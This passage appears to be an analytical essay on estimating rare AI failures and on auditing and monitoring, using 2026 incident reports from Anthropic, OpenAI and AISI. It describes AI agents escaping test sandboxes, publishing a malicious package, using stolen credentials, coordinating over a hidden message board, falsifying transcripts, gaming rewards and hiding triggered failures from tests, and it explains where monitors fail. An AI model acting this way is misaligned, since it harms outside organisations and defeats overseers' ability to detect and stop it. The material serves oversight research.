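Researchers could also train a model to lower its own estimated probability of failure. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is almost the same as adversarial training, because both train on failures that a search has found. Training on an estimate from activations could reduce failures that nobody has found. Wu and colleagues showed that a model can be trained on a calculated estimate. They taught one very small network to imitate another without samples, though this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.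 Nobody in this line of research has yet used the technique to remove a rare dangerous behaviour from a language model.

### If the model chooses when to fail

Most of these experiments treat failures as chance events on inputs from a source the testers know. A model working against its developer could choose when to fail, and how much of the evidence still applies depends on how it chooses.

A model might try to evade tests by failing at random on one answer in a billion, too rarely for the tests to catch. This would probably work poorly against testers who have the model's weights. The failure's probability follows from the probabilities the model computes for each token, so importance sampling can in principle estimate it, provided the testers know what a harmful answer looks like and the altered model they sample from produces such answers.

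A model that misbehaves only after a signal is much harder to detect. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If no test query mentions that date, every elicitation probability may be close to zero, which would be correct for the queries tested. The forecasting method extends a gradual trend, but here the probability jumps from almost zero to almost one as soon as the signal appears.

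Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a range of inputs wide enough to give some probability to anything the model might encounter in use. If one in a billion of these inputs contains the signal, the true failure rate over that range is 1 in a billion, but in 2032 the rate in real use could be 100%. Testers could therefore learn from the estimate that the model is dangerous, but not how often it will fail in use. They would also need to define catastrophe so strictly that a well-meaning model could never cause one by accident, since even one accident per million inputs would hide a failure rate of 1 in a billion.

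Importance sampling over inputs would still have to find the signal. It might find a date, but not a long password that only the model recognises. Wu and Hilton give the example of a program that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces one particular code is practically impossible, but estimating that code's probability is easy because the codes are spread almost evenly. The possibility of estimating a probability without finding such an input is the main reason to keep working on activation methods, even though importance sampling did better in the first comparison.

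But that advantage is still theoretical for a model that hides its intentions. The recombining method assumes that two parts of the activations are independent, and a model that acts only when several conditions coincide could violate that assumption. Wu and colleagues think estimates for adversarially chosen networks would probably need a record of how the network was trained or selected. A developer has such a record for its own models, but nobody has shown how to use it for this purpose.

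Adversarial training has a similar weakness. It does not correct the model's response to the signal if the search never produces it. If the search produces an unconvincing version of the signal, the model may learn to recognise tests, much as the system in Christiano's warehouse example could learn to falsify figures only when nobody could correct it.

If a model can tell tests from real use, a low estimated failure rate is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because it may be hiding failures during tests. A harmful answer that turns up once in 10,000 samples is still evidence of danger, because it is a real failure.

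Jones and colleagues suggest measuring elicitation probabilities during deployment as well, using real queries instead of invented ones. If the risk rises gradually, the developer could then see it rising before the first failure. But if the risk jumps when a signal appears, and one action is enough for irreversible harm, the first query to reveal the danger may also cause the harm.

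## What the records of deployed systems show

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AISI each reported that AI models had attacked real computer systems or people during security tests. Their reports provide numbers for the detection formula. A 2% random audit would probably have missed Anthropic's incidents, which involved a handful of runs among more than 140,000. It would almost certainly have caught OpenAI's, which involved about 700 AI agents, but OpenAI already had several warnings and responded too late.

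The incidents occurred in tests with some of the usual safeguards turned off, not while the models were serving customers. They are poor evidence of how often public products fail, but better evidence of how well developers monitor their own use of AI, which often involves unreleased models.

### Six runs in 141,006

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic says it reviewed 141,006 runs, six of which were part of the incidents (quoted in Willison, 2026). Four of those six runs affected the same organisation.

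A run is one complete attempt at a task. If auditors had read a random 2% of these runs, or about 2,820, they would have had an 11% chance of reading at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, they would have needed to read about 55,000, or 39% of the total. Anthropic says in a later assessment that each run in the incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In these tests, a model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged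 to security companies that were checking new packages, so the damage was smaller than it could have been.

Mythos 5 did all this in one run, which a 2% audit of whole runs had a 2% chance of including. With the same amount of reading, auditors would have been much more likely to see part of it if they had sampled individual actions. The run contained about 1,880 actions. The model had decided to publish the package by about action 70 and published it around action 1,400, after hundreds of actions trying to register accounts and find a phone number. A random 2% of actions would have included about 27 from the stretch in between. If the actions were evenly spaced, that stretch lasted at least seven hours, so auditors who reported within half an hour could have stopped the run before publication, but those who reported the next day might have been too late.

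Anthropic came close to testing whether auditors would have recognised those actions one at a time. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result that the model had received from a computer, without the rest of the record, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, whereas during the incident the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Recognising a real system is different from recognising an attack on it, but these actions were harmful because the systems were real. The fragments were easier to judge than the whole record in this case, unlike in the earlier example of two code changes that open a security hole together.

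### The fourth incident and the wider scan

No audit of the 141,006 runs could have found a fourth incident, because the set did not include its transcript (the record of what the model wrote and did). Anthropic had relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the incident in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It occurred in a January run of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Financial auditors who sample a company's accounts similarly miss debts that the company left out of them.

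Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. It first flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search again found the four known incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and no other cases of similar or worse severity.

The second pass, a targeted search, covered 1.9% of the transcripts, about as many as a 2% random audit. A random sample of that size would have had about a 13% chance of including any of the seven runs, and about a one in two million chance of including all four incidents. For a 95% chance of including even one run, auditors would have had to read about 167 million random transcripts, which at five minutes each would take one person about 7,000 years of full-time work. The targeted search did much better because all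 four incidents left the same kind of visible sign.

A model that switched off a log or planted a security hole in its developer's own code might leave no such sign, so the reassuring result applies mainly to harm done over the internet. The result also depends on Claude having judged 9.2 million transcripts correctly. If Claude had wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, people would also have had to sort about 9,200 false alarms from seven real cases.

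Searches like this are good for learning what went wrong, but they come much too late to prevent it. The January incident was discovered about seven months after it happened.

### Ten runs in 122

AISI's incident came from a much smaller set of 122 runs, in which seven models tried to break into two simulated computer networks that AISI was comparing. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools. It reported that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

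Auditors who read 32 of these runs at random would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one of the ten. A 2% audit would have covered only two or three runs and had about an 18% chance of including one. With so few runs, AISI could review all of them, using automated scans and experts.

Nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5, which made 43 in total. One came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 35, and none came from the other five models. If AISI had known in advance to focus on Mythos 5, a random sample of 11 of its runs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the nine. Most of the unsanctioned actions came from one run, in which a single agent made a sustained effort that included trying to insert malicious code into a public software project. A random sample of 32 of the 122 runs would have had a 26% chance of including that run.

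AISI discovered the incident through its general security monitoring, which flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. But the unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July, so most of the delay came before the alert. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran, which could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

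About 8% of AISI's runs involved unsanctioned actions, almost 2,000 times the rate of 0.004% in Anthropic's first search. The rates probably differ mainly because the models had different opportunities. AISI's models all had internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. When Anthropic later built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Anthropic warns that this rate is probably too high, because the AI system running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 also usually treated the whole environment, correctly, as simulated.

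A low rate in the records can therefore mean that the dangerous situation was rare, even if the model often behaves badly in it. A developer who found six bad runs in 141,006 might conclude that the model rarely behaves badly, then open an internet connection and see the rate rise a thousandfold. A change in conditions can also lower the rate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models' tendency to break into other systems during one security test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

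### Too late rather than too few

In the OpenAI incident, a random sample would have contained plenty of evidence. OpenAI was running a difficult security test on several models, including one it never intended to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the test launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those later took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

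A random 2% audit of the runs would have had about a one in 1.4 million chance of missing all 700 attackers, and even a 0.4% audit would have had a 94% chance of including at least one. The evidence also appeared early, as more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first message on 8 July. A 2% audit of runs would have had a 64% chance of including at least one of the first 50 agents, and a 2% audit of messages would have included about 20 of the first thousand.

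OpenAI had warnings well before that. The table combines the dates in its OpenAI technical report and its shorter public account.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity caused an outage, and responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service |
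| 7 July | Security tests resumed after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new way to exchange messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

This seems more like a latency failure than a sampling failure. Warnings had alerted OpenAI's staff to similar activity at least three times before the break-in, but the company had not acted on their full meaning. A higher audit rate would have given it one more warning. There is still a case for calling it a sampling failure, because the monitors that OpenAI uses to read its models' written reasoning did not run on these tests, so their audit rate was zero. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise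 concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others.

The decision on 27 June is closer to a recognition failure, because responders looked at the activity and judged that the test could continue. Some of the delay was also organisational. The leaders handling the July outage did not know that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered, although another team had seen messages in May. Latency therefore seems the best single description, if it includes the time a warning takes to reach somebody who understands it and can stop the run.

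Auditors had more than two days between the evening of 8 July and the start of the attack on 11 July. A random audit that gave verdicts within a day would probably have been fast enough. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Waiting for each run to finish before auditing it adds the length of the run to the delay. Such an audit could have been too late however quickly people read, because many of the agents kept working until 12 July.

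Once the attack began, there was much less time. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a single weekend. Over 48 hours, that averages about one event every ten seconds, or 180 in half an hour.

OpenAI could have used the test's results to choose which runs to audit more often. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Auditors who concentrated on the unsolved tasks would have found most of the trouble by examining 22% of the test.

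### How long it takes to withdraw a model

The argument that one catch is enough assumes that the developer can withdraw the model at once. OpenAI took longer to withdraw its unreleased model. The alert came on 19 July, and by 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked down the weights. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. Staff then found another saved version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

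Withdrawing a model also leaves its earlier changes in place. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using material that the earlier agents had left. In AISI's tests, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had created. Retraining or shutting down the first model would not have removed the material or the accounts.

Late discovery does much less harm if the developer can undo the error. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. One sign was that it had begun addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company threw away three days of training, changed the tasks and restarted from an earlier copy of the model. The fault had appeared many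 times before anyone acted, but the company could still undo it. Auditing and retraining handle this kind of failure well.

### From a sample to every run

Before the July incidents, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the runs had finished. It has since extended automated review to most other internal use of its most advanced models as agents.

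OpenAI had gone further in monitoring its staff's coding agents. In March 2026 it said an AI monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, was reviewing 99.9% of the work staff gave them. The monitor had access to everything the agent had seen, written and done, and the more serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes. OpenAI counted about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level.

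The remaining 0.1% came mainly from unusual or local set-ups that the monitor did not reach, so an agent working there had no chance of being reviewed, however many bad actions it took. The July break-in exposed a bigger gap, because the 99.9% applied to coding work and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a security test. A developer can therefore monitor almost all of one activity and none of another.

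By late August 2026, OpenAI required its monitors to cover all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For GPT-6 Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other tool use.

Developers can afford to check everything only because each check is much cheaper than a careful audit. In METR's investigation, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits on around 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 per transcript, including the cost of their experiments. At that rate, auditing the 55,000 runs in the Anthropic example would cost roughly $17 million.

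For rare harms, a rough check of every run usually catches more than a careful check of a few. A monitor that recognises 80% of bad runs has an 80% chance of catching a single one, while a perfect audit of a random 2% of runs has a 2% chance. But if the monitor never recognises a certain kind of harm, the audit's 2% chance is the only protection left, so it is worth carefully auditing some of the runs that the monitor has passed. These audits would quickly reveal a blind spot that came up often, but they would probably miss one that let harm through only once.

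### What the monitors missed

If every run is reviewed, the chance of catching a single bad run is the recognition rate, *q*. Anthropic tested four kinds of monitor on its incidents.

| Monitor | When it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New monitors for attempts to leave a test environment | Before the action | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Filters against hacking by customers | During the session | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
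| Claude Code's check on risky actions | Before the action | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning | Afterwards | Missed Mythos 5 and caught the others |

The incident that the last monitor missed was the one Anthropic considers most worrying. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was at risk. Running the same monitor on the transcript again would probably give the same answer. This is the case described earlier, where auditors never recognise certain kinds of bad action, so auditing more often cannot help.

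The customer filters caught everything, but they flagged more than 40% of the model's steps in each transcript. Anthropic doesn't use them in security tests because they raise so many flags there that blocking on every one would make the tests impossible to run. A high recognition rate is much easier to get if the developer can tolerate stopping a lot of legitimate work.

Results like these also favour the monitors, because both companies tested them on failures they already understood. Anthropic built the best-performing monitor after the incidents, specifically to detect attempts to leave a test environment. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the break-in to make its monitor better at spotting the same behaviour. The monitors could recognise a much smaller share of unfamiliar failures.

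Human reviewers can also wrongly dismiss a correct alert. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer. Reviewers may be more likely to make this mistake after seeing a few thousand false alarms.

An audit also needs an accurate record, because even a flawless auditor can reach the wrong verdict from a false one. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own monitors read. The two findings may concern different records.

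When a developer uses its own models as monitors, a monitor may share the faults of the model it watches or, in the worst case, deliberately fail to report it. OpenAI's staff say they check each run several times with different monitors, including older models. This should help more with recent faults than with those that have persisted across model generations.

### Stopping the action before it happens

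Even with complete coverage, there is a delay between detecting a problem and stopping it. Under its August rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something concerning. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour, enough time for roughly 350 recorded events at the pace of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI is working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

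Anthropic's new monitor for its own tests checks for attempts to leave the test environment before the computer carries out the model's command. If it detects one, it blocks the command, ends the task and alerts a person. This can prevent harm that takes only one action, as long as the monitor detects it.

The monitor ends the task, which matters because an agent that is allowed to continue may need stopping many times. The Claude Code check, by contrast, blocks one action and lets the agent try another. A reminder is a weak response to a bad action because its effect fades quickly. Anthropic tried reminding Mythos 5, at points close to its harmful actions, that it must not touch any system outside the exercise. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

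### Incidents that nobody has found

Known incidents have increased as more people have looked for them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two outside testers, one of them AISI, announced further cases on 4 August. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which large companies' AI agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or made up results. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that companies are legally required to report an incident only once they know about it, and that few other developers could afford a search on Anthropic's scale.

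Most of the evidence comes from the companies, and their first accounts can be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, saying the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models claimed to believe.

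METR's report is more independent, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from it. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note. The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier warnings or OpenAI's response, so the evidence for a latency failure comes mainly from OpenAI's account. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent METR investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

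The known incidents are also unlikely to be typical of the ones that matter most for auditing. An outage, unusual network traffic and a victim's investigation helped reveal them. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight, so its searches have not been tested against a model that did. Suppose searches find nine in ten easily noticed incidents but only one in ten hidden ones. If there had been five hidden incidents, there would be a 59% chance that none had been found.
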